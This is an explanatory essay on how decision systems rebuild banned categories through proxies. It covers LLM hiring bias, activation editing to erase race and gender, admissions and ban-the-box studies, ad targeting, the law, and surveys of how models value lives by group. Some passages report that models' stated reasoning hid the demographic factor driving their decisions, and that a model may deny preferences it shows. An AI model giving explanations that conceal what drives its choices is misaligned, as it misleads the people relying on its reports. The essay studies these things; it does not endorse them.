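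Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in place. For example, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to give yes-or-no answers about candidates for a job at Meta.

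Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. To test whether the praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture explained the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase. They found gaps of similar size.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap came back when the models also had to be highly selective. An employer who read only the models' explanations would have found no evidence of a preference. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. None of that reasoning mentioned race or gender either.

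In another test, they removed the names and added one line saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. They paired Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta, so that location and academic standing would be broadly similar. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, whereas the models in the mortgage experiment had mostly charged Howard graduates more.

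### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks next used affine concept editing, which moves everyone to a neutral point along a direction. They had to limit this to models whose internal activity they could change: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that signal race or gender, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
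2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find each group's average position along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, move every activation to the midpoint along u, at every layer and for every word:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

In the earlier two-number example, the groups' average positions were 7.8 and 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. If both numbers vary equally, the person at (6, 5) moves to (4.62, 3.16), which has position 5.3. Plain projection would instead move them to position 0, where neither group normally lies. In practice, setting the position to 0 stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

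The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked in the college test, although the directions came from a separate data set that signalled race in other ways. If the college had affected decisions only through the word "Howard" or its perceived prestige, removing a direction learned from those other signals should have made little difference. The result therefore suggests that the college affected decisions largely because the models associated it with race. This edit is a better test than the similar one in the mortgage study, which the researchers had tuned on the same applicants they used to test it.

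The models remained useful. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 lost 0.5, the larger Gemma-3 model lost 1.1, and the smaller one lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. This is close to dissolution as defined for the rescue agent, because group membership largely stopped affecting the models' decisions and they otherwise judged candidates much as before.

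Karvonen and Marks didn't try to remove all information about race and gender from the models. An edited model may still associate nurses with women, for example. Their evidence concerns interview decisions, with two races, two genders and no detailed job descriptions. It doesn't show that the edited activations contained no information about race or gender.

### Edits that missed part of the bias

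Other researchers have had more mixed results editing smaller parts of a model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) studied how three models guess a patient's race from clinical notes that mention only clues such as a language or country of origin. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

Hu and colleagues identified neurons that seemed to promote words linked to each race. One set promoted explicit labels such as "Asian", and another promoted associated countries and languages. They forced these neurons to strongly negative values, which reversed their usual contribution. Reversing the label neurons eliminated each model's most common error in the cases they tested, but reversing the country and language neurons removed only part of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated, because many of them respond to such clues.

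This result is uncertain evidence that proxies are harder to remove than labels, because the model had to answer with the name of a race. Reversing neurons that promote the word "Asian" may have blocked that answer without changing what the model inferred about the patient. Stronger edits also damaged the model's output, and at the highest strength Qwen 2.5 7B gave no usable answer in 63% of cases. Guessing someone's race wrongly is also different from preferring one race to another.

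*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) came closer to testing a stereotype. Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2 9B to match 41 occupations with races, and measured how far its answers for each occupation were from an equal split among four races. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, to find features that contributed to the model's answers, and set those features to zero.

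Removing the features that most helped the model link names to races reduced the overall racial skew by 34%, while the model's accuracy at recognising the race associated with a name fell by only 2.1%. So the model could give fairer answers by losing much of the stereotype, without losing the category itself.

The average combines opposite changes, since the skew fell for developers and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller describe a contrast between technical and manual work, though the skew also fell sharply for cashiers and sheriffs. Another way of choosing features raised the overall racial skew by more than 95%. Many of the features that mattered responded to formal or technical language rather than mentions of race, which suggests that the stereotypes depended partly on proxies.

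These increases resemble rebinding, but nobody trained the model after the edit, so it could not have learned new proxies. Removing some influences on an answer can expose others that they used to offset. If a rescue agent had one tendency to favour northern surnames and another to favour southern districts, an engineer who removed only the second would make its favouritism worse.

### Training after the concept is gone

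None of the hiring models received further training after the edit. Karvonen and Marks also reapplied their edit every time a model ran, which is at least part of the reason the preference didn't return. A harder test is to erase the concept, train the model further, and see whether the concept returns.

Belrose and colleagues did a small version of this with a set of short professional biographies. A classifier predicted each person's profession from the activations of the language model BERT, and they measured how much more often it recognised the profession of one gender than of the other. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

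A proof by He and colleagues offers a likely explanation. LEACE equalises the averages for all men and all women, but the gap compares men and women within the same profession, where differences can remain. Because the measure squares each profession's gap before averaging, it doesn't show whether the old bias came back. A reverse bias may have appeared instead, just as subtracting 0.6 from every Northerner's score ranks trained Northerners below trained Southerners.

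Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, got a more encouraging result from the same biographies. They trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. They then inspected 67 features that the classifier relied on, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and removed those. Finally, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. They tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

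| Classifier | Answers that matched profession | Answers that matched gender | Accuracy for the worst-served of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

An answer unrelated to gender would match it 50% of the time, so the answers' dependence on gender did not return. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method of finding the features.

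But profession also predicted the right answer perfectly in the training data, so recovering gender could add nothing once the classifier was using profession. There was also little opportunity to recover it, because the retraining changed only the final classifier and the language model underneath could not develop new features. A tougher test would add label bias to the training data and let the whole model change. The deletion experiments suggest that more of the bias would return in that case.

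Models have recovered quickly when researchers retrained the whole model on a task that needed the missing concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how strongly each responded to place names and disabled the top half. In one model, DistilBERT, the overall F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to similar words. Those neurons then represented a mixture of their old concept and the recovered one.

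This is the clearest case of a model rebuilding a concept that researchers had removed from it. Place names aren't a social group, though, and the models' task required recognising them. Disabling half the neurons is also a crude edit. In another of the models, disabling the same number of neurons at random did more damage than disabling those linked to place names, so the drop in performance doesn't always measure the loss of the concept.

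Training for an unrelated purpose may also weaken an erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) raises this concern about image generators, because a company that removes a concept before release can't control how its customers train the model later.

None of these experiments combines the three conditions that would matter most for the rescue agent: a social group, a reward for favouring it, and further training of the whole model while the edit stays in place. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such an edit could get around it by encoding the group nonlinearly. That seems plausible, because Akbari and colleagues found nonlinear traces of race and gender even in models that had no incentive to preserve them. The hiring results suggest that most of the bonus could disappear if engineers remove "Northerner" from the rescue agent and never train it again. But if people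 keep rewarding the agent for saving Northerners, it could relearn the category from accents and surnames.

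## Bans on using a category in institutions and deployed systems

A law can forbid an admissions officer to use race, but it can't remove the concept from the officer's mind the way engineers can cut one out of a model. The officer still has the category and usually the same aims, so a ban is not an ontology shift. It is more like telling a rescue agent to stop consulting its list of Northerners while leaving its goals alone. Bans are still useful evidence because they are natural experiments, changes that researchers can study without having arranged them. They show what decision-makers with something at stake do when they can no longer use a category directly.

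### Race-blind admissions

In 1996, California's voters banned racial preferences at public universities, and a federal court ended them in Texas. Many colleges still wanted a racially diverse class. *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006) works out the best policy for a college in this position.

In their model, the college predicts each applicant's academic performance from traits such as test scores, grades and family background. It wants the strongest possible class with a certain number of students from a disadvantaged group. If it may use race, it sets a lower cut-off for that group, which amounts to giving every member the same bonus. Under a ban, it should instead rank applicants by this score:

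score = predicted performance + θ × P(member of the group | other traits)

Both parts are weighted sums of the same traits. If a trait has weight β in predicting performance and γ in predicting membership, its weight in the score is β + θγ. A regression coefficient has the same form when the group variable is left out of the data. This is also the rescue agent's rebinding formula, with θ in place of the fixed bonus of 0.5.

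The college, however, chooses θ and can keep raising it until the class contains as many members of the group as it wants. In the earlier loan example, deleting the group left a bonus of 6 points for living in the north, which preserved 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap. A lender that wanted to restore the whole gap could raise this bonus to 16.7 points. Non-members in the north would then gain more than any member used to, while members elsewhere would gain nothing. A decision-maker with a target for the group can therefore end up with a much larger proxy bonus than one who only translates the old rule.

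A college can also help a group by relying more on traits that don't distinguish that group from others. Fryer and colleagues describe a college whose applicants from different racial groups have similar extracurricular activities but quite different test scores. Giving more weight to activities and less to scores raises the lower-scoring group's share of the class, although activities reveal little about anyone's race.

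To estimate how much worse a college's class would be if it couldn't consider race, the researchers used records of students who entered seven selective American colleges in 1989. They imagined that each college could keep only half of these students but wanted black students to remain the same percentage of the class. They predicted each student's class rank at graduation from test scores, high-school rank, parents' education, family ties to the college, and the income and racial make-up of the student's zip code. They then calculated the best class each college could choose with and without considering race.

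The best race-blind policy gave less weight to test scores and more to high-school grades and social background. Compared with a policy that used race, it lowered the class's average predicted rank by less than one percentage point at one college and by more than 6.6 at another. At most of the colleges, the loss was similar to the loss from ignoring grades or test scores. The proxies also helped Hispanic students, who were outside the intended group, so more of them got in, while fewer white and Asian students did.

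These figures describe what colleges could do rather than what they did. The researchers had no data on rejected applicants, which they acknowledge could bias their estimates in either direction. They also assumed that colleges would want as much diversity as before. They call this assumption implausible, because a ban makes diversity harder to achieve and colleges would probably settle for less.

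Studies of actual admissions suggest that colleges turned to proxies, but that these only partly made up for the ban. *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies and Student Quality*, by Kate Antonovics and Ben Backes (2014), used the University of California's records to estimate how its campuses weighed applicants before and after the ban. The campuses changed the weights they gave to test scores, grades and family background, which offset a substantial part of the fall in minority admission rates, but far from all of it. In *Winners and Losers*, Mark Long and Marta Tienda (2008) found a similar pattern at Texas universities, where the new weights helped black and Hispanic applicants but didn't restore their former share of admissions.

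The shortfall could mean that the available proxies were too weak, that the tradeoffs were too great, or that the universities had become less committed to the goal. Admissions figures alone can't show which explanation is right. But they rule out full dissolution, unless the universities coincidentally changed their views on the merits of test scores when the ban took effect.

Fryer and colleagues also argue that if a college favours traits for their link with race, applicants will over time have less reason to work on traits that predict performance. In the extreme case of a lottery, every group gets its proportional share of places, but studying doesn't improve anyone's chances. In their model, nearly everyone stops making a high effort under any race-blind policy as the target approaches proportional representation, provided that some applicants wouldn't make that effort whatever the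 college did. A college that can use race directly avoids this problem, because applicants still compete on performance within each group.

### Hiring without criminal records

"Ban the box" laws remove the question about criminal records from job applications, usually postponing it until later in hiring. They are meant to give people with records a fairer chance. The forbidden category is the record, and the worry is that employers will use race as a proxy for it.

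Suppose an employer deducts 10 points for a criminal record and believes that 30% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. If the employer can't ask about records, the same reasoning leads it to deduct 3 points from every black applicant and 1 from every white applicant. Applicants with records gain, white applicants more than black applicants, and black applicants without records lose the most.

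Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested for this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were young men, and the researchers randomly varied whether they had distinctively black or white names and whether they had a felony conviction. Among employers that asked about criminal records before the laws took effect, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After these employers removed the question, the difference grew to 43%.

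An employer who simply disliked black applicants should have favoured white ones all along, but the initial gap was small, so most of the later gap probably came from guesses about criminal records. That makes it a case of rebinding in which employers with a preference about records began using race as the proxy, though it had mattered much less before.

Whether the laws reduced black employment is less certain. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times, using the Current Population Survey. They estimated that the laws lowered the employment rate of young black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

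Anne Burton and David Wasser re-examined this result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024). After they corrected errors in how the laws were coded, data from the Current Population Survey still gave a similar estimate. But data from the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, showed no statistically significant effect, and the two estimates differed significantly. In *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020), Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws helped people with convictions get public-sector jobs and found no evidence that employers had started discriminating against young minority men.

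These results can be compatible. A rejected applicant may find work with an employer that never asked about records, so a large gap in callbacks may not lead to a large gap in employment. Public employers may also have less freedom to act on guesses. The callback experiment is still good evidence that some private employers switched to a proxy, but the effect on black men's employment is in serious doubt.

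### Facebook's audience tool

Colleges and employers can choose to use a proxy, but Facebook's advertising software did something similar without anyone at the company having to intend it. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. In 2019, Facebook settled a housing discrimination lawsuit by agreeing to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, zip code or stated interest in men or women.

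Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions the same deliberately skewed lists, compiled from public voter records. To measure gender and age, they ran ads and used Facebook's figures on who saw them. Facebook didn't report race or party, so for those they estimated how much each new audience overlapped with large lists of voters whose race or party they knew.

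| People on the advertiser's list | What the researchers measured | Original tool | Tool without the protected fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men | Men among those who saw the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of known black / white voters in the audience | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of known black / white voters in the audience | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
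| Democrats | Share of known Democrats / Republicans in the audience | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of known Democrats / Republicans in the audience | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

Changing the list from all men to all women raised the proportion of women who saw the ad by at least 95 percentage points with the original tool and at least 86 with the new one. So removing gender and the other fields left roughly nine-tenths of the effect. The results for age were similar, with a list of people aged 18 to 24 producing an audience with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

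The race results are less certain because most people in the new audiences weren't on the voter lists. In the table, the racial skew is slightly larger after the change. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the skew persisted but was slightly smaller.

They also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff, 11,000 of which matched real users, and gave the list to the new tool. The job ad went to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

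The researchers don't think Facebook implemented the settlement incorrectly. The tool's task was to find people like those on the list, and if everyone on the list is a woman, anything that distinguishes women from men on Facebook helps it do that. The list acts like biased training data, and users' online behaviour makes their gender easy to infer. In the experiments on deleted attributes, this combination produced the largest gaps.

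Ads aimed at a balanced list could also reach a skewed audience. When the researchers advertised different jobs to the same target audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender, 72% of those who saw the supermarket ad were women and 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence ad were men. Facebook's system also estimates who will respond to each ad, so the settlement had changed only one possible source of skew.

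### Estimating race to balance the ads

After a further settlement with the US government in 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, used a very different remedy. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built a system that adjusts who sees each ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the system compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. For example, if men account for 50% of all ad views among eligible users but only 40% of the views of a particular ad, the "variance" is 10%. The system then changes the ad's bids to bring the two distributions closer.

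Meta gets gender from users' profiles but has to estimate race from surnames and zip codes. The 2019 settlement had removed zip code from the audience tool because it is a proxy for race, but three years later Meta was using zip codes to estimate race in order to correct a racial imbalance. The part of the system that changes the bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest estimate of the imbalance, but not the viewer's race. It learned from past data which bid changes would reduce the imbalance. This resembles the image networks that learned to represent gender more clearly when researchers trained them to produce equal scores.

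The settlement required a variance of no more than 10% by estimated race for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running the same ads with and without it. The system reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer different people for the same money. The settlement's terms also allow Meta to reduce a gap by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people, or by showing it to fewer people in the better-served group. A method that split the advertiser's budget instead reached more people in every group and cost less, so the loss of reach resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for reducing variance.

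### Mortgage models and more flexible prediction

A study of American mortgages is strong evidence against the assumption, which the Facebook audit might suggest, that a gap between groups in the output of a model without race usually means the model has reconstructed race. In *Predictably Unequal* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues used loan records to predict which borrowers would default, with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. They found that black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the switch also increased differences in interest rates between groups and within them.

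The study considers two reasons why a better model might do this. One is triangulation, in which the model combines permitted features to reconstruct an excluded characteristic such as race. The other is flexibility. A traditional model may assume that each extra dollar of income reduces risk by the same amount, while a flexible model can learn that it reduces risk a lot for poor borrowers and hardly at all for rich ones. The researchers compared models with and without race and concluded that the changes came mainly from flexibility.

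A small example shows how flexibility can widen a gap without any information about race. Suppose a lender has 300 applicants, 100 in each of three income bands, and only income affects their risk of default:

| Income | Actual risk, which a flexible model learns | Prediction from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 16% |
| Middle | 6% | 10% |
| High | 6% | 4% |

Fifty of the applicants belong to a minority, with 30 in the low band and 10 in each of the others. The straight line gives the minority an average predicted risk of 12.4% and everyone else 9.5%. The flexible model's averages are 13.2% and 9.4%. The gap grows from 2.9 to 3.8 percentage points, although the flexible model hasn't reconstructed anyone's group. Adding group membership as an input wouldn't change any of its predictions, because its inputs already include everything that affects the risk.

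The new model stops making an error that had favoured low-income applicants. This example involves no group preference, so there is nothing to rebind, though someone who saw only the larger gap could not know that. One may still object to the gap, especially if past discrimination explains why minority applicants have lower incomes.

The mortgage result is also what one would expect from the experiments on deleted attributes. The models learned from actual defaults, not from loan officers' opinions of applicants, so training didn't reward them for reproducing a preference. For the same reason, the result is only limited evidence about rebinding. It shows that a gap can widen without much reconstruction of race, but not what would have happened if the models had learned from prejudiced decisions. The researchers also modelled lending themselves rather than auditing a lender's own software.

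There are also two explanations for the best-known case of a biased hiring program, an experimental tool that Amazon built from past résumés to rate job applicants. In 2018 Reuters reported that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is label bias in favour of men. Isley and colleagues suggest that the tool may instead have lacked some job-related information that correlated with gender, and so used gender as a stand-in. They note that the two problems are often impossible to tell apart in practice. According to Reuters, Amazon made the tool neutral towards those particular words but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually abandoned it.

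### How the law treats proxies

American law increasingly depends on why someone chose a proxy. In July 2025, the US Justice Department published guidance for organisations that receive federal money, such as universities. It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with race, sex or another protected characteristic, or uses it intending to help or harm a group. Its examples include recruiting in certain areas mainly because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome if the real purpose is to favour certain races. The law firm Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes the guidance as non-binding, so it only sets out the administration's view of the law.

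On this view, the college in Fryer and colleagues' model acts unlawfully because it gives weight to traits for predicting race. Using the same traits would be lawful if the college did so only because they predicted performance. A proxy that unintentionally disadvantages a group raises a separate issue, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programmes, which makes intent even more important.

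In 2019, the US housing department proposed letting a company defend a model by showing that its inputs weren't close substitutes for protected characteristics and that it predicted a legitimate outcome. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that Facebook's 2019 settlement took essentially this approach, and that their audit showed it wasn't enough.

European law gives more weight to effects. Under EU rules on indirect discrimination, a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Claimants don't have to prove that the decision-maker intended the disadvantage. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that most non-discrimination laws don't apply if an AI system sorts people into new classes that don't correlate with protected characteristics,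 even though this may be unfair.

A company usually has to know who belongs to a group to find out whether a system disadvantages that group. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, including data about ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 makes a limited exception that allows them to use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules don't specify how a company should examine its data or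 how much effort is enough.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amended rules took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

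Under a test of intent, the rescue agent's designers could defend a bonus for the northern dialect by showing that they never meant to favour Northerners. A test of effects would require them to justify the bonus by its contribution to the rescue, and they might need to record who was a Northerner to measure the effect.

### The same weights for different reasons

A test of intent depends on something that decisions alone can't reveal. Suppose two colleges each add 3 points for applicants from poor neighbourhoods. One does it because many of those applicants are black and it wants more black students. The other has found that students from poor neighbourhoods do better at college than their test scores predict. If the colleges have the same applicants and otherwise use the same weights, they will admit the same people, so no statistical analysis of those admissions can determine which college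 wanted more black students and which wanted only better predictions.

More data of the same kind won't help, but a change in circumstances might. If black families moved out of the poor neighbourhoods and white families moved in, the first college would have a reason to drop the 3 points and find another proxy, while the second would keep them as long as the neighbourhoods still predicted good results. The ban-the-box experiment benefited from a similar change, which let researchers compare how the same employers treated applicants of different races with and without information about criminal records.

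Such changes are rare, and several things often change at once. A college may also have both motives, or members of its admissions committee may have different ones. Investigators can look for intent in emails and minutes, but people who know their motive is unlawful have good reason not to write it down.

The rescue agent is easier to test because engineers can create the change themselves. They can give one copy of the agent a simulated region where the northern dialect is common among Southerners, tell it so, and keep everything else the same. If the agent moves its bonus from dialect to whichever feature now identifies Northerners, its preference is for the group outcome.

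## Surveys of how models weigh lives by nationality and other groups

The rescue agent's engineers wrote how much it favours Northerners into its utility function, but any group preference in a language model comes from training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. Since 2025, several researchers have asked models to choose between saving people of different nationalities, religions, races and sexes. These surveys provide evidence about whether current models have group preferences at all. They can't show what happens to a preference when its category disappears, because they name the groups outright.

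### From forced choices to exchange rates

The best-known method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. It produces exchange rates, which state how many lives of one kind a model treats as worth one of another. There are four steps:

1. Describe two outcomes, such as 600 Christians being saved from a terminal illness and 500 Muslims being saved from one. Ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only the answers "A" and "B". Ask ten times in each order and record how often the model picks each outcome.
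2. Give every outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and adjust these numbers until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible.
3. For each group, fit a curve through the utilities of saving different numbers of its members: U(N) = a ln(N) + b.
4. Find the numbers of lives at which two groups' curves have the same utility.

The second step uses a Thurstonian model, in which the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

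P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the square root in the formula gives 84%.

The method would give the right answer for the rescue agent. The agent values N Northerners at 1.5N and N Southerners at N. The curves ln(N) + 0.405 and ln(N) rank those rescues in the same order, because ln(1.5) is about 0.405. The two curves give equal values when there are 1.5 Southerners for each Northerner.

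The exchange rate also depends heavily on the slope a. When two curves have the same slope, the rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap between them. If the gap stayed at 0.405 but the slope were a quarter as steep, one Northerner would appear to be worth about five Southerners. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

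### GPT-4o's rates for nationality and religion

Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life as worth roughly ten Christians'. They note that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

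These answers followed a pattern. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that, across a broader set of 500 outcomes, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Utility functions generally fitted the choices of more capable models better.

A good fit shows that a model's choices are consistent, but consistent choices can still be partial. The rescue agent's choices are perfectly consistent, and they favour Northerners. The paper's rates for nationality and religion come from GPT-4o alone, so they can't show whether more capable models treat groups more equally. The paper found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which it attributes to overlapping training data. If that is right, a preference found in one leading model may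 well exist in others.

### Race, sex and immigration status in later models

In late 2025, a pseudonymous writer called Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and other groups. The differences by race were often larger than the ones GPT-4o had shown for nationality:

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One Black life worth 8 white lives, one South Asian life worth 18 | Women preferred |
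| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One Black life worth about 12 white lives, one South Asian life worth about 17 | One man worth about two-thirds of a woman |
| GPT-5 | One non-white life worth about 20 white lives, non-white groups nearly equal | Women preferred |
| Grok 4 Fast | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave results for race much like GPT-5's. Arctotherium speculated that xAI had deliberately made Grok 4 Fast egalitarian.

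More capable models were not consistently more impartial. GPT-5 treated most groups more equally than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. But GPT-5 valued white people far below everyone else, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as unequal as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The most egalitarian model, Grok 4 Fast, was a smaller and faster version of another model.

The results for immigration status reveal more about what these preferences track. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" highest on that list, at over 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so a preference about the people themselves would give both terms about the same weight. One commenter suggested that the models respond to how favourably each phrase tends to be used in their training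 text. If so, the gap between mothers and fathers should be smaller than the gap between women and men, since "mother" and "father" are both warm words.

A preference for a phrase, like a bonus for a bare label, should disappear when the phrase is removed. The immigration result doesn't show that the racial and national preferences work the same way, because nobody in this debate has tested those groups under several names.

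### News of a saved life

A more basic objection is that the original question may not measure the value of a life. Another pseudonymous writer, Nostalgebraist, re-ran the paper's code with one change. The original question offers a choice between some people being saved and some other people being saved, and doesn't mention what happens to those not chosen. In the new version, each option also stated that the other group would die. The table gives the value of one life, with a Japanese life or an atheist's life set to 1:

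| Group | Original question | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japanese | 1 | 1 |
| American | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the differences shrank. The implied value of a Nigerian life fell from about 12 American lives to 2. The online publication Pirate Wires puts the original result at roughly 20 to 1. Nostalgebraist wasn't sure the remaining differences were distinguishable from noise.

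Nostalgebraist's explanation is that the original question asks which of two pieces of news is better, and news about a saved life carries other information. Suppose you hear that doctors have saved someone in Nigeria from malaria. Malaria is common there, so you mainly learn that someone survived. If you hear the same about someone in the United States, you also learn that someone caught malaria there, which might mean an outbreak. You could value both lives equally and still prefer the first piece of news.

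The rescue agent could give misleading answers for the same reason. If it knows of a flood in the north, news that somebody has pulled a Southerner out of the water suggests that the flood has spread, so even an agent with no group preference would rather hear that a Northerner had been saved.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the researchers had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies. They had added the words "who would otherwise die" to rule out differences in health care between countries as the cause, and this hardly changed the rates. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. Nostalgebraist answered that in that case it was misleading to describe the results as the value of lives in different countries, since most readers would take that to mean the value of the lives themselves.

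The NeurIPS version moves the exchange rates to an appendix and acknowledges part of the problem. It explains that the questions describe outcomes relative to an unspecified baseline, so each model can assume its own. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured will assign little value to news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues report that this causes little distortion in practice.

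The version that states the deaths is the better measure of group preferences because it is closer to the decision a rescue agent faces. It suggests that GPT-4o had at most a modest preference by nationality, rather than one of ten or twenty to one. The paper's own checks don't contradict this. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, but a correlation can stay high when every gap shrinks by the same proportion, so it is poor evidence about the size of an exchange rate.

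### Letting the model choose neither

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the possible answers instead. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using two rating scales. The four-point scale required the model to lean towards one country in each pair, and its answers again favoured some nationalities over others. The five-point scale had "No preference" in the middle, and the model chose it for every pair.

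Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. In Australian hiring tests of other models, an apparent disadvantage for minority candidates similarly vanished once the models could declare a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that models can express indifference even when they have to choose. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. It thus seems to pick the first option when two outcomes are about equally good. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, so a model that was indifferent between nationalities should have had exchange rates near 1.

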